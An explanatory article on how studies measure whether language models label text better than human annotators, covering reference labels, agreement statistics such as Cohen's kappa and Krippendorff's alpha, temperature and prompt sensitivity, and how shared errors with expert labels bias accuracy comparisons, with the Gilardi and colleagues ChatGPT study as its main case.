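# How claims that language models outperform human annotators are measured

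## What does it mean to say that a model labels text better than people?

Text annotation means giving each piece of text a label from a fixed set, following written instructions. Social scientists do it to turn writing into data they can count, such as the share of newspaper articles that treat immigration as a matter of crime. Computer scientists do it to get examples for training a program and others for testing it. Since 2023 researchers have given more and more of this work to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can follow the same instructions a person would read. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers from leading social science journals and found 27 that used a language model as a measuring instrument. In 25 of those, the model annotated or coded data.

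Many studies report that models label text better than paid annotators, not just faster and more cheaply. For most labels, though, there is no fact to look up. A reader has to decide whether a tweet supports a law, for example, so a researcher who wants to score one reader's answer has to compare it with another reader's.

### One tweet and its labels

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), the best-known study of this kind, includes a task about Section 230, a US law that protects websites from legal responsibility for what their users post. The instructions, or codebook, consist of a general introduction to content moderation, a few sentences on the law, and a request to read each tweet carefully and classify its stance towards the law as positive, negative or neutral. They contain no worked examples and no rule about sarcasm.

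Here is an invented tweet: "Sure, repeal Section 230. Can't wait to hire a lawyer before every comment." A careful reader will probably label this positive towards the law, but a hurried one may see the word "repeal" and choose negative. The correct label also depends on whether the task asks about the law or its repeal. The article's methods section describes the task as stance on *repealing* Section 230, which would make the tweet "against".

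Three kinds of annotator then label the tweet. The trained annotators were political science students who had learned this project's instructions and worked independently. The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks that generally paid a few cents each, according to Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk*. (Amazon set its closure for 30 September 2026; Prolific is one of the platforms researchers use instead.) Gilardi and colleagues admitted only workers in the United States with a good record on the site, and let no one label more than a fifth of the tweets for a task. The model, GPT-3.5-turbo, received the same codebook and labeled each tweet in a new session so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

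Each tweet received two labels from students, two from crowd workers and four from the model. Suppose both students choose "positive", the crowd workers split between "positive" and "negative", and the model returns "negative" all four times. Because the students agree, the researchers treat "positive" as the correct label, or reference. Accuracy is the share of labels that match the reference. On this tweet the crowd workers score one out of two and the model scores zero out of four, even though the model's labels all agree with each other and the crowd workers' labels don't. If the students had disagreed, the researchers would have left the tweet out of the accuracy calculation.

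The people a model is compared with may be student assistants who know the instructions well but aren't experts in the subject, or experts who have never seen the instructions. Annotators' own claims of expertise don't help much in predicting how well they label. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, crowd workers who called themselves experts in English scored 68.5%, those who did not scored 69.0%, and local students scored 80.8%.

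### How researchers make a reference label

Sources often call reference labels "gold" labels or ground truth, which suggests that they are more certain than they usually are. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines a reference standard more modestly, as the best available method for establishing whether a medical condition is present, and even that method can be wrong.

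The simplest way to make reference labels is to ask one expert. This is quick, but it provides no second opinion for judging how debatable the labels are. A common alternative is to have several people label each item and take a vote. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, had at least eight crowd workers label each tweet for its stance on a target such as atheism or Hillary Clinton. They mixed in questions whose answers they had already settled and excluded workers who got fewer than 70% of these right. They gave a tweet a stance label only if at least 60% of its annotators agreed, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary, and 28% of the tweets did not meet it. Average agreement with the majority label was 73.1% on the full set and 81.85% on the remaining tweets. Part of that gain may come from discarding careless work, but part comes from discarding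 hard tweets, which makes the remaining set an easier test.

Researchers can also discuss the labels with each other. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) had two experienced annotators separately label 924 sentences from German restaurant reviews, in batches. After each batch, the two discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines, and in a later round they revised the labels on 48 sentences. Discussion can catch slips and expose vague instructions. It also gives the people who make the reference labels a shared understanding that a crowd worker or model with only the written instructions may lack.

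A version that takes less work sends only the disputed items to a further judge. In *Mawqif-XT* (2026), a dataset of Arabic tweets, three people labelled each tweet and a fourth assigned the final label when they disagreed. This further judgement is called adjudication, whoever makes it.

Readers often cannot tell which of these methods produced a dataset's final labels. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) surveyed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Among those whose datasets had several labels per item to reconcile, 34% reported a majority vote and 14% reported that someone went through the items by hand. In 46%, the method was unclear or missing.

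### Measuring agreement

When two annotators label the same items, the easiest measure to calculate is percentage agreement, the share of items on which they chose the same label. But it includes agreement by chance, which is more likely when one label is much more common than the others.

Take 100 invented tweets that annotators A and B sort into "neutral" and "takes a side".

| | B: neutral | B: takes a side | Total |
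|---|---|---|---|
| A: neutral | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| A: takes a side | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 75 + 5 = 80 tweets, or 80%. Now suppose that each had handed out the same totals at random. Both would have said "neutral" on 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of tweets and "takes a side" on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, so chance alone would produce 74.5% agreement. Cohen's kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieved:

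kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For A and B, kappa is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each annotator had instead called half the tweets neutral, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60.

Cohen's kappa works for two annotators who have both labelled everything. Krippendorff's alpha handles larger groups and missing labels. It starts from disagreement:

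alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It is also about 0.22 for the table above. Fleiss' kappa, another related measure, applies to groups of annotators when every item has the same number of labels. In *Mawqif-XT*, all three annotators agreed on 62.95% of the stance labels, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.564.

Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, treated a value of 0.8 as reliable and values between 0.667 and 0.8 as fit only for tentative conclusions. Klie and colleagues found that most of the published alphas they collected were below 0.667, though they also point out that such cut-offs have no theoretical foundation. Low agreement may mean that the annotators were careless or that sensible people read the text in different ways.

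High agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct. Two annotators who both take sarcasm at face value will agree on our Section 230 tweet and both be wrong. Shared errors are mistakes that two annotators make on the same items more often than chance would produce. No agreement statistic can detect them, because it counts them as agreement. An outside check helps a little. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, used the majority vote of German-speaking crowd workers as the reference label. An expert then relabelled 120 of the 1,200 items without seeing the votes. The expert's average kappa with individual workers was 0.65, while the workers' average kappa with each other, across all 1,200 items, was 0.47. This is some reassurance that the crowd was converging on labels an expert would recognise.

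### Five meanings of "better"

The most common meaning is *closer to expert labels*, a standard that predates language models. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested whether untrained workers on Mechanical Turk could do the work of experts. They collected ten crowd labels per item on five tasks and compared them with existing expert labels. When the task was to rate the emotions in news headlines, a single worker's ratings had an average correlation of 0.43 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.58 for another expert, where 1 is a perfect match. Averaging the ratings of four workers was enough to equal one expert. Researchers came to accept crowd workers through the same kind of comparison in which models now outperform them.

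The same comparison remains the standard check on models. Desai and colleagues counted 50 separate measurement tasks in their 27 papers, and for 39 of them the researchers had compared the model's output with reference labels. Many such comparisons don't also score a separate group of human annotators. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025), for example, deliberately scores models against expert labels without testing crowd workers, so its accuracy figures don't show whether a model beats them. A study that scores both could show that the model matches the experts' labels more often than the crowd does. It could not show that the model labels better than the experts, because their labels count as right by definition. A mismatch is also hard to interpret. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, list three possibilities: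 the model is wrong, the human label is wrong, or the text and the coding rule allow more than one defensible answer.

"Better" may instead mean *more consistent*. Studies often report agreement between two people next to agreement between two runs of one model, as if these were the same quantity. Agreement between runs is closer to asking one person the same question twice. It indicates how much the labels would change on another run, but not whether they are right. Donhauser and colleagues ran the model Gemma 3 27B five times on restaurant reviews, identifying topics such as food or service and the sentiment about each. Agreement between the runs was 97 out of 100. Agreement between students was only 63, partly because two of them had misread the guidelines. The researchers then took a majority vote within each set of labels, trained another model on each result, and tested it against the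 expert reference. Yet the model trained on the students' labels scored slightly higher, at 85.7 compared with 84.9 for the one trained on Gemma's.

A model may also be *right more often where it and people disagree*. To measure this, someone rechecks the disputed items and decides which answer was better, a method called selective adjudication. Snow and colleagues came across a small example by accident when they asked workers which sense of "president" fitted each of 177 passages. The majority vote differed from the expert label only once, by nine to one. That passage began with a reference to the Egyptian president, but the expert label gave the sense as the head of a company. Rechecking only the disputed items could show which side is right more often on those items, but not how accurate either side is overall, because nobody checks the items on which both made the same mistake. FDA guidance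 warns makers of medical tests against this practice for much the same reason.

Another approach is to test whether the model is as good a member of a panel of annotators as a person, without using an answer key. Individual people disagree with the majority label too, so a model's 80% match with that label means little until we know what a person would score. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) use a replacement test. They draw several human labels for each item, replace one with the model's label, and check whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a small margin. Nakamura and colleagues make a similar comparison without replacing labels. They compared 13 models with three PhD students on tasks from 14 political science studies and found that recent models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. Crowd workers agreed with the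 students much less. A result like this could show that a model agrees with a group of annotators as well as its members do, but not that the group is correct.

Lastly, a model may come *closer to an independently known fact*. If the person who wrote our tweet had also answered a survey question about Section 230, researchers could score the model, the crowd workers and the students against that answer rather than against any group's opinion. This could show that a model infers the fact more often than experts do, but not that it follows the codebook better, because a text may not reveal what its writer thinks. Mohammad and colleagues therefore let annotators answer that a tweet held no clue to the writer's stance. An annotator who gave that answer for a bland tweet by a committed atheist would have followed the instructions without identifying the writer's actual stance.

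## What did the best-known study measure?

The claim that ChatGPT labels text better than crowd workers became news in late March 2023, when Gilardi and colleagues posted a draft of their article online. Mechanical Turk workers responded within days. In *Beware the Hype* (2023), members of Turkopticon, a group that campaigns for better conditions on the site, objected that the draft covered only tweets and had not been peer reviewed. They also pointed out that one of its findings was about agreement between runs of ChatGPT.

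The journal PNAS published a reviewed version in July that also covers news articles. It makes two claims that are easy to confuse: that the model's labels were more accurate than the crowd workers' on most tasks, and that they were more consistent than those of any human annotators in the study, including the trained students.

### The texts and the tasks

Most of the material came from an earlier project on how people discuss content moderation, the decisions that sites such as Twitter make about which posts to remove or flag. The students had already labelled those texts so that the researchers could train a classifier. Only the tweets from January 2023 were new.

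| Texts | Number | Model's accuracy on relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets on content moderation, 2020–21 | 2,382 | 70% |
| Tweets by members of the US Congress, 2017–22 | 1,856 | 83% |
| Newspaper articles on content moderation, 2020–21 | 1,606 | 81% |
| Tweets on content moderation, January 2023 | 339 | 59% |

That makes 6,183 texts. The relevance task was to decide whether a text was about content moderation (or, for Congress, about politics). The other tasks were to identify a text's stance on Section 230, choose among six topics, decide whether the text presented content moderation as a problem or a solution, and pick one of fourteen policy frames. A frame is the side of an issue that a text emphasises, such as its cost or its fairness.

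Not every task was possible on every set of texts. Members of Congress tweet about too many subjects for a question about Section 230 to make sense. For the newspaper articles, the researchers tried to have people label stance, topics and policy frames, but reported that the attempts failed, so the comparison leaves those tasks out. A test scored against human labels can only include tasks for which people produced usable labels, so the study did not show how the model would have handled the others.

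On average, the model's measured accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers'. Each of its labels cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price of a crowd worker's label, which was therefore roughly nine cents. Despite this lead in accuracy, the model scored only 59% on the 2023 tweets, a weak result because random guessing between the two labels would match the reference half the time. Always choosing the more common label might have scored higher.

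### What counted as accurate

Because the reference was whatever label both students gave, the students could not score lower than the model, and if the model corrected a mistake they shared, that would have counted as an error. Excluding the texts on which the students disagreed removed around a fifth of the total on average, and those texts were presumably harder than the rest.

Accuracy in this sense depends heavily on definitions the researchers created for their own project. Under the codebook, a tweet that Twitter has marked as "disputed" is irrelevant, because it is an example of moderated content and doesn't discuss moderation. Many sensible readers would call such a tweet relevant if asked whether it had to do with content moderation, and their answer would be counted as wrong only because the project needed a narrower category.

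This is less of a weakness than it may sound, because the researchers wanted labels that fitted their categories, and an annotator who applied some other reasonable definition would have been no use to them. The students' labels are also unlikely to contain mistakes copied from the system under test. The earlier study appeared in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November of that year, so the students almost certainly labelled most of these texts without seeing a language model's answers.

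### Was the test a hard one?

Gilardi and colleagues argue that the tasks were hard. They had developed most of the categories for their own purposes, some tasks had many classes, and the students often disagreed. They used a codebook written for people and added nothing to suit ChatGPT. The model was more accurate on tasks where the students agreed more often (a correlation of 0.46), but its lead over the crowd workers tended to be larger where the students agreed less (−0.37). They suggest that ChatGPT's advantage may grow with the difficulty of the task. If each task counts as one observation, though, there are only about a dozen, and correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

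They also mention testing several variations of the prompt, the text sent to the model, before settling on the final one, but they don't report how they chose it. If they picked the one that scored best on these same texts, the model had a small advantage over the crowd workers.

The tweets from January 2023 help check whether the model did well because it had seen the material in training. The older tweets and articles could have been in its training data, but the 2023 tweets could not have been if that data ended before January 2023. The model still did much better than the crowd workers at telling problem from solution in the new tweets. Its accuracy on relevance was 11 points lower than for the older tweets. The researchers attribute the drop to tweets about the suspension of particular users, for which the prompt gave no examples, and conclude that memorisation isn't a major issue.

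That explanation fits the codebook by Gilardi and colleagues. Its instructions for the relevance task mention platform rules, government regulation and flagging, but complaints about suspended accounts appear only in the separate instructions for topics. The students worked on one task after another for the same project and may have applied what they learned from the topic instructions to the relevance task, whereas the model processed each tweet separately. The drop alone can't settle the question about memorisation, because the subjects of the tweets had changed along with the date. But memorisation seems unlikely to explain the lead on the other task.

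At most, the accuracy result shows that GPT-3.5-turbo, given only the written codebook, reproduced the researchers' categories better than these crowd workers did. That is useful to someone with two million tweets to sort. How far the result applies to other annotators depends on how careful these workers were.

The result extends to other models. In *Open-source LLMs for text annotation*, Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues (2024) enlarged the same four datasets to 9,777 texts and kept the same definition of accuracy. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both beat the crowd workers on all eleven tasks, and LLaMA-2 70B, which anyone can download, beat them on nine. The study came from the same research group and used the same kind of reference labels, so it is more an extension than an independent check. The group still advises anyone with a new dataset or task to label at least 100 texts by hand and measure the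 model against them.

### Two runs of one model

The second claim concerns what the article calls intercoder agreement, which is the percentage of items that two people, or two runs of the model, labeled the same way. Agreement was 56% for crowd workers and 79% for students. For the model, it was 91% at the default temperature of 1 and 97% at a temperature of 0.2.

Content analysts have long distinguished agreement between different coders from one coder's stability over time. Krippendorff, in *intercoder agreement with atlas.ti*, treats the first as stronger evidence than the second, and accuracy against a trusted standard as stronger than either. Two students can understand a codebook differently, so their agreement is some evidence that the instructions lead different readers to the same codes. Agreement between two runs of a model doesn't provide that evidence, because both runs share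 whatever understanding the model has.

Lowering a language model's temperature makes its runs agree more often. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, then draws one at random. A temperature of T makes each probability p proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives "negative" an 80% chance on some tweet and "positive" 20%. Two runs will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. At a temperature of 0.2, the probabilities are proportional to 0.8⁵ and 0.2⁵, so "negative" has a 99.9% chance and the two runs agree 99.8% of the time.

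The model is no better at interpreting the tweet than before. Its expected accuracy on the tweet has risen from 80% to 99.9% if "negative" is correct, or fallen from 20% to 0.1% if "positive" is correct. Agreement has risen by the same amount either way.

Gilardi and colleagues found that lowering the temperature seemed to increase consistency without reducing accuracy, and recommended it. Alizadeh and colleagues mostly confirmed this. Agreement between runs of LLaMA-1, which they used through a chat service, rose from 46.7% at a temperature of 0.9 to 84.8% at 0.2. The exception was judging the relevance of the 2020–21 tweets, where the lower temperature raised agreement but reduced accuracy for both LLaMA-1 and GPT-3.5.

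A system can even agree with itself perfectly while getting everything wrong. The article and the codebook differ on whether the stance task was about repealing Section 230 or about the law itself. A program that classified every tweet correctly, but on the wrong one of these two questions, would always label supporters of the law as opponents and opponents as supporters. On the tweets that take a position, its agreement between runs would be 100% and its accuracy zero. Correcting for chance wouldn't reveal the error, because its kappa between runs would be 1, the maximum.

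If each text has one correct label, the agreement between two annotators sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. When they differ on a text, at most one of them is right, so if they agree on a share g of the texts, their average accuracy can't exceed g + (1 − g)/2.

| Source of the two labels | Agreement | Highest possible accuracy | Lowest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crowd workers | 56% | 78% | 0% |
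| Two students | 79% | 89.5% | 0% |
| Two runs, temperature 1 | 91% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Two runs, temperature 0.2 | 97% | 98.5% | 0% |

The crowd workers' 56% agreement therefore means that many of their labels must have been wrong, whatever the right answers were. The model's 97% agreement is compatible with almost any level of accuracy. By the same reasoning, the students would have averaged at most 89.5% accuracy against any key that gave each text one correct label. They score 100% in the study because the researchers set aside the texts on which at least one student must have been wrong.

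The study's results suggest that the model can repeat its errors from one run to the next. On the 2023 tweets, its relevance label differed from the students' about 41% of the time. Suppose that two runs disagreed on 9% of these tweets, the average across tasks at the default temperature. With only two labels, exactly one run would be wrong on each of those tweets, which accounts for 4.5 of the 41 points. Both runs would therefore have made the same mistake, by the students' standard, on more than a third of the tweets.

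### Changing the wording

Within days of the first draft, Reiss (2023) examined consistency in *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification*. He asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether each of 234 texts from German-language websites was news. He wrote ten versions of the instructions, tried each at two temperatures (0.25 and 1), and repeated every combination ten times, for 46,800 answers.

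When he repeated the same instructions at the low temperature, Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.9. The 97% figure comes from the same setup, and the model looks just as dependable here. For two sets of instructions that differed only in using "rate" and "rating" instead of "classify" and "classification", alpha was no higher than 0.6. Across all 45 pairs of instructions, it averaged 0.43 and fell as low as 0.24, though one of the ten sets was a much longer codebook, so some pairs differed by more than a few words. Taking the majority answer from several runs improved consistency but did not show whether the answers were correct, and he warned that consistent answers need not be valid. He did not compare the model's answers with human labels.

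The texts still contained menus and other leftovers from the web pages, which probably made the results worse. But the pattern also appears on cleaner data. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, treat each rewording of a prompt as another coder, which is closer to comparing two students than repeating the same prompt is. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo up to 500 texts for each of twelve tasks and repeated the original prompt 30 times. Agreement was high on most tasks. When another program paraphrased the prompts, alpha fell below 0.8 or fluctuated on several tasks, even when the paraphrases stayed close to the original. One of these tasks was judging stance in tweets from Mohammad and colleagues' dataset. Because a "highly stable classifier can still be wrong", they recommend the procedure as a check to run before measuring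 accuracy.

The wording of a prompt can affect accuracy as much as the choice between a model and a crowd worker. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning for sorting 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a number or a place. With the temperature at zero, GPT-4o mini matched the reference labels on 80.8% of questions when the prompt told it to examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer. It matched 54.6% when the prompt asked what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect. This 26-point gap is about as large as the average lead that Gilardi and colleagues reported. Running either prompt repeatedly would have done little to reveal the gap. Taking the majority answer from ten prompts raised accuracy by about 9% compared with using one.

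The problem persists with newer models. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4, label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They kept the definitions fixed and varied practical choices that a researcher might make without much thought: whether to ask about both kinds of language together, whether to send one tweet at a time or six, and whether to ask for a confidence score. They ran each of the twelve resulting designs three times.

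The median kappa was 0.91 between runs of the same design, 0.76 between designs, and 0.54 against the majority label from human annotators. The order was the same for each of the seven models, so high agreement between repeated runs didn't mean equally high agreement in the other two comparisons. The human majority isn't necessarily right about hate speech, and the researchers don't treat it as the truth. The choice of model and design could still greatly affect a social scientist's results, since the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% depending on that choice.

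Questionnaire design also affected the human annotators' labels. Five versions of the questionnaire produced different shares of offensive and hateful tweets from the same set of tweets. Across comparable designs, the spread for the models was 1.4 times the human spread for offensive language and 1.9 times for hate speech. These ratios are rough because the two sets of designs were not identical.

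### How often consistent answers are wrong

Consistent errors are easier to count on exam questions with settled answers than on annotation tasks, where the reference labels are open to dispute. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, asking each one 50 times. In 77% of cases the model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was this consistent in 62% of cases, and 36% of its consistent answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same for both models, so a researcher who chose the more consistent one would have gained little or no accuracy.

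Stronger models make fewer errors, but many of their remaining errors are consistent. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, mostly from professional exams. They varied each question in up to ten ways, for example by reordering the options or translating it, and checked whether the answer changed. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent, and in most of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

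The same data give researchers good reason to check consistency. From the counts that Zhang and colleagues report, about 6% of the highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the others. An unstable label is a good reason to look at a text again. A stable label is somewhat more likely to be right, but how much more likely depends on the model and the task, and researchers need correct answers from another source to measure it. In extreme cases, stability can be useless as a sign of correctness. *When Stability Fails* (2026), in which three language models had to select genes from the results of a statistical analysis, reports near-perfect agreement between repeated runs, along with cases in which a model's list shared no genes with the correct one.

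## Can expert labels show that a model beats people?

Running a prompt again cannot show whether a label is right, so most researchers compare the model with reference labels from experts or trained annotators, who also make mistakes. If neither the model nor the crowd shares those mistakes, the measured gap between them shrinks, but the more accurate one still scores higher. A model that makes the same mistakes as the experts, however, can score higher than a more accurate crowd.

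### Mistakes that nobody shares

Suppose that each text has one correct label out of two. The experts give the correct label on a share g of the texts, and the annotator under test does so on a share a. The annotator can match the experts by being right when they are right or wrong when they are wrong, since with two labels there is only one wrong answer to give. If the mistakes are independent, so that the annotator errs no more often on the texts the experts got wrong than on the rest, then

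measured accuracy = ag + (1 − a)(1 − g)

Take experts who are right 90% of the time. A model with a true accuracy of 98% is right along with them on 88.2% of texts and wrong along with them on 0.2%, so it scores 88.4%. A person with a true accuracy of 90% scores 82%. Both scores are too low, and the model's lead has shrunk from 8 points to 6.4. Subtracting the person's score from the model's gives the general rule:

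measured gap = (2g − 1) × true gap

The multiplier is 0.8 when g is 0.90 and 0.5 when g is 0.75. When g is 0.50, the expert labels are no more accurate than coin tosses, and everyone scores 50%. When g is above 0.50, the better annotator still scores higher on average. The AGI Company's *Calibration*, a technical guide to checking automated judges, traces the shrinkage to a 1954 paper by Bross on misclassification.

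With more than two labels the shrinkage is usually milder, because two annotators who are both wrong may choose different wrong labels. If wrong answers were spread evenly across fourteen policy frames, experts who were right 90% of the time would shrink the gap by only about 11%. But wrong answers tend to fall on the label closest to the right one, which makes the shrinkage larger. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a second model relabelled 1,065 test questions and differed from the reference answer on 37. Of these, 33 had several options, and in 18 of the 33 the second model picked the option that the researchers had marked as easiest to confuse with the reference answer. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have picked it in about nine of the 33 (27%).

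Researchers who know g can also run the formula backwards:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − (1 − g)) / (2g − 1)

This turns 88.4% back into 98%. It also shows that even a perfect model can't score above g. If experts are right 90% of the time and a model scores 89% against their labels, a better model could gain at most one percentage point.

Estimating g is difficult. If two experts label the same texts independently and are equally accurate, their rate of agreement gives an estimate of g. For example, experts who agree on 82% of texts are each right on 90%, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If one expert labelled each text once, g cannot be estimated from the labels.

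*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a more general version for people who check a model's answers. Let s be the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer and α the chance that the checker accepts a wrong one. A model with true accuracy θ then has a measured accuracy of sθ + α(1 − θ), and the multiplier on a gap becomes s − α. Strict or lenient experts don't change the ranking if s and α are the same for the model and the crowd, but these rates often differ. An annotator who tends to make the same mistakes as the experts has a higher α, because the experts' labels match those wrong answers.

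### Mistakes the model and the experts share

Here are four annotators scored on a two-label task against experts who are right on 90% of texts.

| Annotator | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Person, independent mistakes | 90% | 82% |
| Model, independent mistakes | 98% | 88.4% |
| Model that never errs | 100% | 90% |
| Annotator who makes exactly the experts' mistakes | 90% | 100% |

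The perfect model loses a point for every mistake in the expert labels. An annotator who makes exactly the same mistakes as the experts scores 100%, despite being no more accurate than the person in the first row.

Annotators can make the same mistakes without copying each other. Students who learned a codebook from the same lecturer may have picked up the same misreading of it. If the codebook doesn't mention sarcasm, a student or model that follows it literally will label our Section 230 tweet by the word "repeal". Crowd workers who skim the instructions also make many mistakes, but they are less likely to make the same ones.

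*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) reports how two models labelled 50 documents that the reference labels put in the category "other". A Llama model labelled 15 of them as assassinations. Gemma-4-31B labelled nine as assassinations, and all nine were among Llama's 15. If each model's errors had fallen at random, the chance of this overlap would be about one in 500,000. Both models had the same documents, codebook, prompts and reference labels, so the researchers suspect that the disagreements have a common source. A definition in the codebook may be vague, or some of these documents may in fact describe assassinations and the reference labels may be wrong.

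Researchers can test whether annotators' errors overlap if they know how accurate each annotator is. The AGI Company gives the example of two automated judges that each recognise 80% of positive cases and 90% of negative ones. On a set with 75% positives, they should agree on about 72% of items if their errors are independent. If they agree on 95%, they must share many of their errors.

Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagree with people mostly on texts that people themselves disagree on, and that different models also disagree with each other more on those texts. Their 165 crowd workers showed the same pattern. Some texts are harder for everyone, and that alone is enough to invalidate the formula.

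Suppose half the tweets in a set are plain and half are sarcastic. Experts label every plain tweet correctly but only half of the sarcastic ones. A crowd worker gets 95% of the plain tweets and 60% of the sarcastic ones right, for a true accuracy of 77.5%. A model gets 90% and 95% right, for 92.5%. Measured against the expert labels, both score 50% on the sarcastic tweets, because the expert labels there are no better than coin tosses. Only the plain tweets separate their scores, so the crowd worker's measured accuracy is 72.5% and the model's is 70%. The model appears 2.5 points worse when it is actually 15 points better, even though the mistakes are independent within each kind of tweet.

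The bias could favour either the model or the human annotators. *Beyond correlation* (2024) distinguishes random errors, which change when someone repeats the labelling, from systematic errors, which recur, and treats machine errors as more systematic. A tired crowd worker's slips will match the experts' mistakes only by accident. A model's consistent misreading will match them often if the experts misread the text in the same way, and hardly ever if they didn't. This difference between people and models is a matter of degree, since Nakamura and colleagues' crowd workers also made errors on particular texts.

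There is a limit to the damage. With two labels, the model's true lead equals its measured lead minus a correction:

correction = 2(1 − g) × (share of the experts' mistakes that the model repeats − share that the crowd repeats)

Suppose the experts are wrong on 10% of texts, and the model repeats 80% of their mistakes while the crowd repeats 20%. The correction is 2 × 0.10 × 0.60, or 12 points, so a model with a measured lead of 10 points is actually 2 points less accurate than the crowd. The correction can never exceed twice the experts' error rate, even with more than two labels, so shared errors cannot reverse a lead larger than that. For example, the average lead of about 25 points that Gilardi and colleagues reported could reverse only if more than 12.5% of the labels their students agreed on were wrong. A lead of three or four points over careful annotators could reverse unless the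 experts are nearly perfect.

### Scoring the people who wrote the key

However large a model's lead over the crowd, the same labels can't show that it beats the experts, who score 100% by definition.

*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) treats one linguist's labels for 440 sentences from TED talks as the gold standard. The linguist was experienced in the theory behind the categories, which were Affect (the speaker's feelings), Judgement (of people's behaviour) and Appreciation (of things). Linguistics students who had practised for a semester also labelled the talks, with two students per talk. This table shows agreement with the experienced linguist, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

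| | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Large | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The students' figures are a three-way alpha for two students and the linguist, so they partly reflect how well the students agreed with each other. That agreement was similarly low, so removing it would probably not close the gap between the students and the models. The models matched this linguist's labels more closely than the students did, but the researchers had also chosen the models' prompt using the linguist's labels. They tried three prompts on a separate sample and kept the one that matched best.

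Imamovic and colleagues also say that, with a careful design, a model reaches a level comparable to that of a senior researcher. Their data can't support this, because the linguist's labels served as the answer key and so were never scored themselves. A second linguist with the same experience could have labeled the same 440 sentences to provide that score. If the two linguists had agreed at an alpha of 0.45, the claim would look reasonable for Affect, but at 0.80 it would look wrong.

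When a company compares a new medical test with a method that is not an accepted reference standard, the FDA advises it to report "agreement" with that method and avoid the terms for accuracy, because two tests can agree and both be wrong. The same wording would help in annotation papers, since much of what they call accuracy is agreement in this sense.

### Keeping only the texts on which two coders agree

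Researchers often clean up an answer key by having two people label every text and dropping the texts on which they differ, as Gilardi and colleagues did. Suppose that each coder is right 85% of the time on a two-label task and that their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 0.85² = 72.25% of texts and both are wrong on 0.15² = 2.25%, so they agree on 74.5% of texts, and the agreed label is correct on 97% of those. Dropping the other quarter of the texts seems to leave a nearly perfect key.

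That calculation treats every text as equally hard. Suppose instead that 70 texts out of 100 are so easy that both coders always get them right, and the other 30 are so hard that each coder guesses. Each coder is still right 85% of the time. They now agree on 85 texts, the 70 easy ones and 15 of the hard ones, but the agreed label is correct on 77.5 of those, or 91%. The coders therefore agree more often than in the first calculation, but their agreed labels are less accurate.

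Hard texts have also fallen from 30% of the set to 18%, and on those that remain the key is right only half the time, at random. Consider two models that both get every easy text right. The first also gets 90% of the hard ones right, so its true accuracy is 97%. The second gets only 10% of them right, perhaps because it reads all sarcasm literally, so its true accuracy is 73%. On the filtered set both models score 91%, and so would a third person as good as the two coders, so the researchers could not tell which of these annotators is best or worst.

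Real texts vary more gradually than this, but Nakamura and colleagues found that everyone struggles with the same texts, which suggests that the second calculation is more realistic. Someone who plans to label a whole archive also needs to know how well a model labels the hard texts.

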